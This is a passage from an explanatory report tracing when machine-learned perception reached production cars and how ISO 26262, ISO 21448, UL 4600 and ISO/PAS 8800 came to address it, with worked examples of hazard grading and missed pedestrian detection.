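# How long vehicle safety standards took to cover machine learning, and what that predicts for frontier AI

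## How vehicle safety standards are made, and why machine learning is hard for them

A vehicle safety standard sets out how carmakers and their suppliers can show that a part, or a whole vehicle, is acceptably safe. Cars increasingly carry learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Many of these components are used for learned perception, in which trained models detect and classify objects, lanes and free space from sensor data. Carmakers put learned perception on public roads before any safety standard set out how to show that a learned component was acceptably safe. The length of that delay also matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments and companies now want standards for these models, which also get their behaviour from training.

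### Who writes the rules

A standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. A regulation is law in the countries that apply it, and a manufacturer cannot legally sell a new car there if the car fails it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary standards. It is a non-governmental body in Geneva with members in more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/TC 22/SC 37/WG 1*, a catalogue page. Its Technical Committee 22 handles road vehicles, and the committee's Subcommittee 32 (TC 22/SC 32) handles electrical and electronic parts. National standards bodies vote on the subcommittee's work. ISO lists 38 of them as participating members and 14 as observers, and Japan's runs the secretariat. Most of the subcommittee's working groups deal with matters such as fuses, cables and trailer connections. The three that bear directly on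 learned components are Working Group 8 on functional safety, Working Group 13 on driving automation and Working Group 14 on safety and artificial intelligence.

UL Standards & Engagement, an American non-profit, also publishes voluntary standards, but its committees seat members by the interest they represent, not by country. The committee behind UL 4600, its standard for autonomous vehicles, has members from industry, academia, government and retail, according to the organisation's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). For the first edition, the organisation, then called Underwriters Laboratories, convened a panel whose members proposed, reviewed and voted on text.

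Binding rules come from governments, many of which write them together in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains how it works. WP.29 meets three times a year and oversees two main treaties on new vehicles. Under the 1958 Agreement, a qualified majority of the countries present and voting can adopt a UN regulation, which enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months. Under a parallel 1998 agreement, countries adopt "global technical regulations" by consensus vote. The European Union builds the UN regulations into its law on type approval, the process by which a public authority certifies that a vehicle type meets the rules before anyone sells it.

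Under type approval, an independent test institution writes a report and the authority bases its approval on it, according to VDA, the German car industry's association. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. VDA holds that this bars the country from the 1958 Agreement, but *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from OICA, the international association of vehicle makers, says the agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative. Either way, governments made the 1998 treaty to bring in countries that do not use type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*.

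In June 2026 WP.29 adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the procedure for a UN regulation allows six months from notification, so the earliest date is late December 2026.

### From proposal to published standard

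An ISO project has a dated record of its progress, because every step has a number in ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*. The rules for each step are in the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook ISO shares with IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology.

A project begins as a proposal (stage 10). Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 32 at least five of them must also commit experts to the work. The secretariat then registers the project in the work programme (stage 20), and a working group writes a first draft. National bodies comment on a committee draft (stage 30), then have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft (stage 40). If that draft needs technical changes, they usually have another six weeks to vote on a final draft (stage 50). Publication is stage 60. Code 90.92, "to be revised", means the committee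 has decided to rework a published document, whose existing text stays on sale in the meantime. Code 95.99 marks a withdrawal.

At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks in total, not counting the time spent writing and revising. ISO cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of entering the programme, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. These figures come from the 2026 edition of the Directives, and older projects ran under older editions. A committee may also study a subject for up to 24 months as a "preliminary work item" before it proposes a project, so the registration date can fall well after the work began.

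ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. How much agreement a committee needs depends on which of four types of document it wants to publish.

| Document | Vote needed to publish | May it contain requirements? | Lifespan |
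| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical report (TR) | Simple majority of participating members voting | No | No fixed limit |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Simple majority of participating members voting | Yes | Six years at most |
| Technical specification (TS) | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Yes | No fixed limit |
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | No fixed limit |

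The PAS is the fast route. A committee may use it when the market urgently needs a document, and the only stage it cannot skip is a single eight-week ballot. However, the committee must convert the PAS into another type of document within six years, or ISO withdraws it. The subcommittee chose this route for its document on artificial intelligence in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO published it in December 2024 and lists its present stage as "to be revised", so the deadline for converting it is the end of 2030 at the latest.

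### The levels of driving automation

Regulators and standards writers classify vehicles by who does the driving, using a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering society. Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the human driver stays in charge at Levels 0 to 2. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

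| Level | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The human drives; the system warns or steps in for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The human drives; the system either steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human must watch the road throughout | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | The system drives; the human must take over when it asks | A traffic-jam system that lets the driver read |
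| 4 | The system drives within set limits; no human need stand ready | A driverless taxi in one part of a city |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could | A hypothetical car with no such limits |

Systems at Levels 1 and 2 provide driver assistance, and those at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). The limits in the Level 4 row are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work.

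A system's level on the scale does not depend on how its software was made. Emergency braking is Level 0, but it may use a trained model to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Learned components could therefore reach ordinary buyers in cars that nobody would call automated, and a standard that applies only to driverless vehicles would not cover those components.

### Why a pedestrian detector resists classical safety engineering

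A pedestrian detector finds people in camera images. To make one, a developer collects many images, pays people to draw a box around every pedestrian, and runs a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's boxes match the ones people drew. On the road, the model produces boxes many times a second, each with a confidence score, and the braking software acts on those that score above a threshold.

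In classical safety engineering, engineers list the hazards, derive requirements from them, and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test that checks it. This works well for a brake controller, because an engineer can write "release pressure within so many milliseconds if the wheel locks", find the lines of code that do it, and test them.

A pedestrian detector is hard to specify because nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like. "A person on foot" fails for someone in a wheelchair, someone carrying a mattress, or a child whose legs are all that show beneath a parked van, and there are endless other exceptions. Developers therefore use examples in place of a complete specification. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that a learned system's assumptions lie in its architecture and training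 data, while the assumptions about where it may operate lie in the test data. The gap in the specification comes from the task, so a detector made of hand-written rules would have it too.

But an engineer could read the rules, whereas a trained detector has only weights, with no lines a reviewer can point to as satisfying "detect children". Ullrich and colleagues argue more generally that the established methods of analysis suit systems whose inner workings engineers can inspect, and do not carry over directly to a model that only reproduces a relation between inputs and outputs.

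Machine learning also produces an unfamiliar kind of error. Safety engineers have long separated random hardware faults, which occur at a measurable rate, from systematic faults such as coding mistakes, which programmers can find and remove. A detector that overlooks a man in a dark coat may have neither. The chip can work and the code can be free of mistakes while the model still misses some share of pedestrians. Lowering the detection threshold will catch more of them but also make the car brake for more shadows. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 reflects this difference by listing "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors.

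If the errors are statistical, the evidence must be too, and a lot of it is needed. If the detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, the chance that it passes *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million independent encounters without a miss. Successive video frames of one pedestrian do not count as separate encounters, because a model that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the road. Ullrich and colleagues report that researchers still do not know how differences between training data and operating data will affect safety.

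Retraining a model puts the earlier evidence of its safety in doubt. If a developer adds ten thousand night-time images to fix a weakness after dark, the procedure adjusts weights throughout the model, and the new version may do worse at recognizing children at noon. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change in one module doesn't affect another. According to Ullrich and colleagues, fine-tuning a validated model makes the earlier proofs obsolete, so a supplier cannot certify a general vision model once and let each carmaker adapt it.

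Engineers can partly address these problems by adding a second sensor that works on a different principle, restricting the conditions in which the system operates, or running a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. Ullrich and colleagues expect assurance to shift gradually from analysing the design to testing the assumptions in the data, and they think functional safety standards already contain some of this. But they concluded that the methods in use in 2024 could not meet the challenges of AI systems.

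Changing the form of the standard does not remove the difficulty either. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the development of UL 4600, favours goal-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Goal-based requirements state what a developer must show and leave the method open, while prescriptive ones name the method, test or design. UL Standards & Engagement reports his short example of an argument that a vehicle will avoid pedestrians: it manoeuvres around detected pedestrians, and stops if it cannot. Both actions depend on the vehicle detecting the pedestrians, and the developer still has to find evidence that it will.

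### Four standards and the question of delay

Four documents make up the core of the record.

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.
- UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, for vehicles that ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes as operating without human supervision.
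- ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles that use AI, and chiefly machine learning.

People disagree about whether such documents came late. François Guichard, secretary of the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, said in 2024 that settling the rules before the roll-out was normal in motoring, and that regulations for electric cars had been ready before the cars reached the market (The Star, *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves*, 2024). Ullrich and colleagues wrote the same year that in their treatment of data and of the system's whole life cycle, the car industry's AI safety standards lagged behind even the general AI standards, which were themselves unfinished. Both can be right, because Guichard was talking about approval for self-driving vehicles, while Ullrich and colleagues were writing about proof that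 the learned components in them are safe.

Measuring the lag between deployment and standards for learned components therefore requires naming a start event and an end event. The lag might start with the first car on sale whose emergency braking used a trained detector, or with the first taxi that carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. It might end with a few pages of guidance, such as the machine learning annex that *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists under ISO 21448, with a PAS that contains requirements, or only with a full International Standard. The lag can differ by years depending on which events are chosen. The first step is to establish when the learned components arrived.

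## When learned perception and learned driving reached public roads

Learned components reached ordinary car buyers between 2007 and 2010, in cameras behind the windscreen. Deep networks, trained models with many layers, followed in 2015. Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020. End-to-end driving, in which a single trained system maps sensor data to a driving path or to controls, reached customers in 2024. Some of these dates are uncertain because companies advertise what a car can do but rarely disclose which parts of its software they trained.

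| Date | Event | What was learned | Who supervised | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | BMW sells cars that read traffic signs | Classification of signs | The driver | At most about 1 million by 2012 |
| May 2010 | Volvo sells a car that brakes for pedestrians | Detection, very probably | The driver, though the car braked by itself | Part of the same million |
| October 2015 | Tesla switches on Autopilot | Detection, and possibly drivable space and path | The driver | Tens of thousands |
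| Early 2017 | Tesla switches on steering that uses its own networks | Perception | The driver | Undisclosed |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public | Undisclosed | Nobody in the car | A few hundred |
| Early 2024 | Tesla releases version 12 of Full Self-Driving | Perception and planning together, on city streets | The driver | Up to about 2 million in the United States |
| May to October 2024 | XPeng and Li Auto release systems they call end-to-end | Perception and planning | The driver | Undisclosed |

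### Trained classifiers before deep learning

The best early source is *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), a draft prospectus from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with camera software and the chips to run it. According to the prospectus, Mobileye's products first went into production cars in 2007, at BMW, General Motors and Volvo. They warned drivers who drifted out of their lane and could help a radar find vehicles for emergency braking. In 2008 BMW added traffic-sign recognition, which Mobileye attributes to "multiclass classifiers", programs that sort an image into one of several categories. Pedestrian detection followed in 2010 on the Volvo S60, which combined a single camera with radar. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, puts the S60's launch in May 2010 in *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*,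 his slides for a 2015 lecture.

The S60's 2010 pedestrian detector was very probably learned, and the 2007 vehicle detector may have been too. Mobileye does not say outright that the pedestrian detector was learned, but it describes its object detection as pattern recognition and tells investors that its road data lets it "train and optimize" its algorithms. CarExpert, a motoring site, reports that Shashua founded the company to develop his academic work on recognising vehicles with machine learning.

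Neither was a modern deep network. Shashua told his audience that the turning point for deep networks came in 2012, when one cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, from about 26% to 16%. Before then, engineers building a pedestrian detector usually chose the features to measure, such as the directions of edges in the image, and a classifier learned from examples how to weigh them. Training determined less of the system than it does today, but it still determined whether the car classified a shape as a person.

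The driver of an S60 was driving the whole time, so the function counts as Level 0. But the car braked automatically, before the driver had a chance to check the decision to brake. Mobileye told investors that validation was crucial for avoiding needless braking, that false alarms from radar-only systems had led to recalls, and that it had more than 30,000 hours of driving data when it developed emergency braking.

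It is unclear how many cars had a learned pedestrian detector in 2010. Mobileye's technology was in 36 models from seven carmakers early that year, but each carmaker chose which functions to include. Mobileye took about five years from 2007 to ship its first million chips, so at most a million cars had its pedestrian detector in 2010.

Mobileye began work on pedestrian detection in 2002, and says that five to seven years usually pass between its first meeting with a carmaker and a car in production. So engineers at the carmakers would have known about these components well before any buyer did.

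Mobileye had an incentive to claim firsts in its prospectus because it was about to sell shares, though it also faced legal liability for false statements. Shashua's lecture agrees with the filing on the main dates, but it also comes from Mobileye, so it isn't independent evidence. CarExpert dates the first Mobileye chip to 2008, not 2007. It seems possible that the dates of these early events are off by a year in either direction, but not by five years.

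### The first deep networks

In the summer of 2015, Shashua showed students two functions that deep networks had made possible. One, which Mobileye calls semantic free-space, labels every pixel of the camera image as road or not road. In his example, the pavement was the same colour as the road and the kerb was only about a centimetre high, so a program that examined only a small patch of the image could not have separated them. The network used the rest of the scene, including a parked car, to locate the edge of the road. The other function, holistic path planning, uses the whole image to predict the path the car should follow, even where there are no lane markings.

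He also said that context "today is not being used" to predict a path. On 3 November, Mobileye (2015) told investors that it had "recently released" both functions. If both statements are accurate, path prediction by a deep network went from the laboratory to a product in the months between them.

Tesla switched on Autopilot in that interval. CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015) dates the software release to 14 October, while Fehrenbacher (2015), in *These are Tesla's new autopilot features*, gives 15 October. The update let a Model S steer within a motorway lane, change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator, and match its speed to the traffic. American owners got it first. Fortune (2015) reported that owners in Europe and most of Asia had to wait for regulators, who approved it by 23 October, though Japan was still reviewing it.

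In a trade-press article, *The Tesla AutoPilot*, Pirzada called Autopilot the first deep neural network on the road and said the networks handled free space, path planning, general objects and signs. He also wrote that path planning worked only where lane markings were clear, and that many of the chip's abilities stayed inactive until Tesla activated them. The claim that a deep network planned Autopilot's path in 2015 is therefore weak.

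The evidence that Autopilot's detection was learned is better, because it comes from a regulator. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined the cars after a fatal crash in 2016. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) describes a camera system with Mobileye's third-generation chip, the EyeQ3, which used a large dataset of images of the backs of vehicles to classify its targets. Investigators found that the side of a lorry trailer would not have counted as a true target in that dataset. They also found that the steering function followed lane markings and the vehicle ahead, which fits Pirzada's remark about the path network. NHTSA did not say whether the classifier was a deep network.

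Tesla may not have been the first. Mobileye had planned to launch the EyeQ3 in early 2015 with seven carmakers. *The Future of Computer Vision and Automated Driving by Prof. Amnon Shashua*, the Eyes of Things research project's notes on another of his talks, records mass production from the first quarter of that year and describes deep networks running on the chip. Another carmaker could therefore have sold a car with a deep network in it some months before Autopilot, without announcing it. Shashua's own slides don't settle the order, because they list hands-free motorway driving as "Now on Tesla" when Tesla's customers did not yet have it.

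Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, which NHTSA classed as Level 1 when only cruise control was on and Level 2 when steering was also on. The owner's manual restricted automated steering to motorways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it anywhere.

Counts of the first fleet differ, but all are in the tens of thousands. CAR magazine wrote of as many as 60,000 owners, probably worldwide, while NHTSA counted only American cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) estimated 25,000 cars when the agency opened its investigation, which covered only the 2015 Model S. When the agency closed the file seven months later, the figure was 43,781, covering the Model S and Model X from model years 2014 to 2016.

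Tesla's launch announcement, quoted in GPS World, called the system "continually learning", but that phrase does not show that the networks in the cars were changing. Pirzada reports that Tesla's method of learning from its fleet was separate from Mobileye's networks, and a company can collect data from cars for months before sending them an update.

### Tesla's own networks

Tesla and Mobileye parted in 2016, after a public dispute over the fatal crash. In October of that year Tesla began building cars with new cameras and a new computer, and said its own neural network would process the sensor data. These cars at first lacked the automatic steering that older Teslas had. Tesla's networks began steering them in early 2017, some months after the first of these cars reached the road.

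Tesla had taken over a job that had belonged to a supplier. A supplier such as Mobileye spends years showing its product to each carmaker, which tests it before ordering. Tesla could train a network, test it and send it to customers without anybody outside the company examining it. It could also replace the network as often as it liked, and retraining puts earlier evidence of safety in doubt.

### Taxis without a driver

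Several rides could count as the first driverless ride by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo (2020) picks a demonstration in October 2015, the same month as Autopilot, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), Waymo began carrying a few hundred selected customers around Phoenix without safety drivers in the summer of 2019. New Atlas reports that 5 to 10% of the rides such a group took earlier in 2020 had no driver.

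On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to everyone in its Phoenix territory. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) says that no human driver was controlling the cars, from inside or remotely. This does not rule out staff advising a car that was stuck. Waymo had about 600 vehicles at the time, only some of them in Phoenix.

The 2020 date, when Waymo's service opened, is the most certain in the record and the most useful for judging standards. Waymo's earlier customers had signed agreements not to discuss their rides publicly, so outsiders had little information before then.

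But that date is for driverless operation, and it doesn't show how much of the driving was learned. Waymo's announcements list lidar (laser ranging), radar, cameras and on-board computers, but don't specify which tasks used trained models and which used hand-written code. Detection was almost certainly learned by then. Prediction of what other road users would do may have been, and whether planning was learned is unknown.

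Caution is needed here because a driverless taxi can depend less on learned perception than an ordinary car with a camera and a lane-keeping function. In his lecture, Shashua described Google's method as recording the route in three dimensions beforehand and then matching sensor readings to the recording. The car can then locate itself exactly, does not need to detect lanes, and can pick out moving objects because the recording contains only stationary ones. Shashua was describing a competitor five years before the public launch, so his account may have been unfair or out of date by 2020.

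### From learned perception to end-to-end driving

For years, automated driving systems usually used neural networks to detect what was around the car and hand-written code to determine how it responded. Tesla departed from this in early 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, an option that requires the driver to supervise. A limited group of customers received it in January and most eligible owners in March. According to Tesla's release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Motorway driving used the older software until late in the year.

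Replacing a separate detector with an end-to-end network makes the system harder to test in parts. With a separate detector, an engineer can check whether the model drew a box around the pedestrian, then test the braking rule on its own. An end-to-end network may produce no such box. If it fails to slow the car, the engineer cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian, mispredicted her path, or learned from its examples that drivers do not slow down in such a scene. Engineers then have to specify good driving as a whole, which is even harder than specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

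In the 2015 slides, nine years before Tesla's release, Shashua listed sensor integration and control decisions among the things networks could do for cars.

Chinese carmakers moved at nearly the same time. XPeng released a system it called end-to-end in May 2024, and Li Auto followed in October. Both systems require the driver to supervise. XPeng described one network for perception and another for planning, while Li Auto paired an end-to-end network with a slower model that interprets unusual scenes. The companies didn't give enough detail at their launch events about how they trained the parts, or what hand-written checks surround them, to establish whether either is a single trained system. Mobileye says on its website that it combines end-to-end networks with purpose-built models, but doesn't say which cars have them.

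The British company Wayve was early to test end-to-end driving on public roads, doing so in Cambridge in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel, but late to reach cars that people can buy. It relies on carmakers for that, and Nissan said in April 2025 that it would sell driver assistance with Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year.

I would put less weight on the architecture in all these cases than on the dates.

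Thousands of customers noticed when the software arrived, but almost the only evidence of what it contains comes from the companies' own release notes and launch events.

### How many vehicles

Mobileye estimated that 3.3 million vehicles had its products by March 2014. Mobileye's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives more than 60 million by mid-2020, and its website gives more than 200 million chips shipped by 2025. The number of cars in use with these chips is lower, because owners have scrapped some of the early cars and a car can carry more than one chip. The total also includes both chips that ran the simple classifiers of 2008 and chips that run recent deep networks.

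NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 2,031,220 Teslas with Autopilot built up to 7 December 2023. Version 12 could have reached at most roughly that many cars in the United States at its release, and the true number was lower because older cars lacked the necessary computer.

Driverless fleets are tiny by comparison. A recall Waymo filed in December 2025 covered about 3,000 vehicles. Mobileye alone had shipped more than 60,000 times that number of chips, nearly all for cars in which a human is responsible for driving.

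### What counts as the first deployment

Each date in this record is the latest possible date for the first deployment, since earlier ones may have gone unannounced. Mobileye claims only that its 2010 system was the first to detect pedestrians with a single camera. Honda was already selling a car in 2004 that used infrared cameras to warn of pedestrians. If that car's detector was learned, the record starts in 2004 instead of 2010.

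A car's date of sale is also a poor guide to when its learned components arrived, because a download can add them without a new model of car. Teslas from model year 2014 gained automatic steering by download in October 2015, and Tesla replaced its hand-written planning code with a neural network the same way in 2024.

Four events are still solid enough to use as starting points. The S60 of May 2010 is the first well-documented car in which a component that was very probably learned could apply the brakes. Autopilot in October 2015 put learned detection into a system that steered for long stretches, at about the time deep networks entered production. Waymo opened to the public without human drivers in October 2020, and Tesla's release in early 2024 extended learning to the driving decisions. The exact timing of each event is uncertain by months, or by a few years for the earliest, but the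 choice among them moves the starting point by almost fourteen years.

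## What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require of learned perception

ISO had no functional safety standard for cars when Volvo put the S60 on sale in May 2010. ISO published ISO 26262 in November 2011, and it at first covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, according to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011). ISO 21448 followed as a publicly available specification in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.

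Both standards apply to a car with learned perception, but they leave a gap. ISO 26262 has detailed rules for developing software, but it excludes how well the software performs when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers performance, but its advice on machine learning is in annexes that a developer can ignore and still claim to follow the standard.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A team lists the ways a function could malfunction, pairs each malfunction with driving situations, and rates every pair for severity, exposure, and controllability. In Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible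 to control).

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. "QM", for quality management, ranks below A and means that the hazard needs no special safety measures. If no rating is zero, the table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM.

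Suppose a memory fault stops the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi from reporting anyone. A collision at town speed can kill (S3), the taxi spends much of its time near pedestrians (E4), and nobody in the car can brake (C3). The total is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. In an ordinary car, the same detector might serve only as a backup to a driver who is watching the road and will almost always brake (C1). The total falls to 8, or ASIL B. The standard therefore requires less rigour for the same software and fault when a human is driving, and learned perception first reached buyers in cars with human drivers.

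Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran this analysis on camera perception for cars at Level 3 and above. They gave the worst controllability rating to misclassification caused by deliberately altered inputs, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. They acknowledge that their ratings come from their own judgement and not from incident data. Another team might choose different ratings.

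For each hazard, the team then writes a safety goal, such as "the taxi must stop if it loses pedestrian detection". The ASIL applies to the goal and to every requirement that engineers derive from it.

### The V-shaped process

Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets out a V-shaped process for software. Down the left side, engineers write the software safety requirements, design an architecture, and then design and code the individual units. Up the right side, they test the units, then the assembled software, then the software running on its target hardware. They check each stage on the right against the specification at the same level on the left.

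At each stage, tables list methods and how strongly the standard recommends each one at each ASIL. For example, the 2011 edition's table of ways for software to handle its own errors recommends graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced service) at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. The table highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at D.

According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, the reasoning behind these tables is that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. Nobody has to measure how often the software is wrong, so the process sets no limit on the share of pedestrians a detector may miss.

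ISO 26262 has never banned learned components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) lets a developer replace a highly recommended method with one not in the table if they explain why the replacement meets the same requirement. In practice, each company using a trained detector had to invent its own substitutes and justify them.

### How many of the methods fit machine learning

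In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo estimated how much companies would have to substitute. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard's first edition, 34 of which apply to individual units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the surrounding architecture by hand. They then sorted the unit-level techniques into three categories.

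| Category | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OK | Applies to a trained model as it stands | Testing inputs at the boundaries of the permitted range |
| Adapt | Applies after some change | A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together |
| N/A | Makes sense only for written code | A rule against using one variable name for several purposes |

Roughly 14 of the 34 unit-level techniques, or about 40%, fell into the N/A category. A significant part of the standard still applied directly, including some techniques for examining the software's internals. For instance, engineers can inject faults into a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, so developers had the least help with the highest-risk functions.

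Part of the mismatch comes from the programming styles the standard assumes, not from machine learning. Salay and colleagues note that the techniques assume languages such as C and Java, and also fit other mature styles of programming badly. They suggest that ISO state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help reviewers understand the code, so the standard could instead call for accepted ways of making software clearer.

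This bias in the techniques was one of five gaps they named. The other four concern hazards, faults, specifications and architecture:

- ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a source of harm from malfunction. A driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road can come to harm when nothing has malfunctioned.
- Trained models have faults of their own, such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network structure, and developers need tools designed to find them. The resulting failure is an ordinary one, a wrong output for some input, so the standard's failure analysis still works.
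- The left side of the V assumes a complete specification at each stage. A training set is always incomplete, and training a model is not the same as verifying it.
- End-to-end driving removes the separate units that the standard expects engineers to check. If a developer retrains the network on slightly different data, any internal structure that resembles units can change arbitrarily.

The researchers recommended that ISO not encourage end-to-end systems. Tesla released such a system to customers about six and a half years later.

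The missing specification is the hardest gap to close. Salay and colleagues credit this point to a 2012 paper on driver assistance by Spanfelner and colleagues, so engineers could read about the problem within about a year of the standard's first edition. Salay and colleagues proposed partial specifications as a remedy. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would let a developer filter out some false detections. For the higher ASILs, they thought better training data would not be enough and the standard should also require safeguards, such as using two detectors with different models and training sets and treating any disagreement between them as a possible mistake.

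Counting techniques is a crude measure, because a naming convention counts as much as a test method. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki refined it by listing 83 methods and giving highly recommended ones twice the weight of recommended ones. They then asked what share of the methods would still apply if a component had no specification, or if nobody could interpret how it worked.

| Condition | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
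| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but reviewers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but reviewers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but the share of methods that still apply cannot exceed the lower figure in each column. A developer could therefore use at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. Both analyses depend on the researchers' judgement of what applies, but even a more generous classification would leave large gaps.

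### The second edition and plans for the third

ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018. Its list of main changes includes requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, references to cybersecurity, and guidance on semiconductors, fault tolerance and software safety analysis. Machine learning is not on the list. The second edition's scope also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when working as designed. That exclusion covers a detector that misses a man in a dark coat when neither the chip nor the code is faulty.

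According to *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a preview by UL, which sells testing and certification, the third edition will adapt Part 6 to machine learning, add guidelines on handling training data, and align with ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in cars. UL also expected ISO to extend Annex C, which covers software configuration, to the configuration of machine learning. It did not expect the new edition to be published before 2027.

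Annex C is normative in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which means a developer must follow it to claim compliance, whereas informative text is only guidance. If the extended annex stays normative in the third edition, it could contain the first requirements on machine learning in ISO 26262 itself.

UL was writing at an early stage, and the text may change before publication. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, a third-edition working draft, still excludes nominal performance. ISO may have carried the exclusion over from the old edition. If it remains, even a version of Part 6 adapted to machine learning would cover how developers build and check a detector but leave the acceptable number of missed pedestrians to other standards.

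### A pedestrian in the glare

ISO wrote ISO 21448 to cover the performance that ISO 26262 excludes. The new standard takes ISO 26262's definition of a hazard and replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so harmful behaviour counts even if nothing is broken (ISO, 2022). It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a Level 2 system steers. These changes close much of the gap that Salay and colleagues found in how ISO 26262 treats hazards.

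The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. An insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the driving situation, activates it.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing on a winter afternoon, with the sun low behind a woman stepping off the kerb. Glare washes out that part of the camera image, the detector's confidence falls below its threshold, and the software draws no box around her. The low sun is the triggering condition. Both the camera and the detector have performance insufficiencies. The camera can't handle very bright and very dark areas together, and the detector does poorly on such images, perhaps because its training set had few of them. If the developers never listed low sun among the conditions the car must handle, the specification is insufficient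 too. ISO calls the missing box an output insufficiency. It leads to hazardous behaviour when the car fails to slow down, and to harm if nobody else prevents the collision.

No component has failed anywhere in this sequence, so an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would find nothing to correct.

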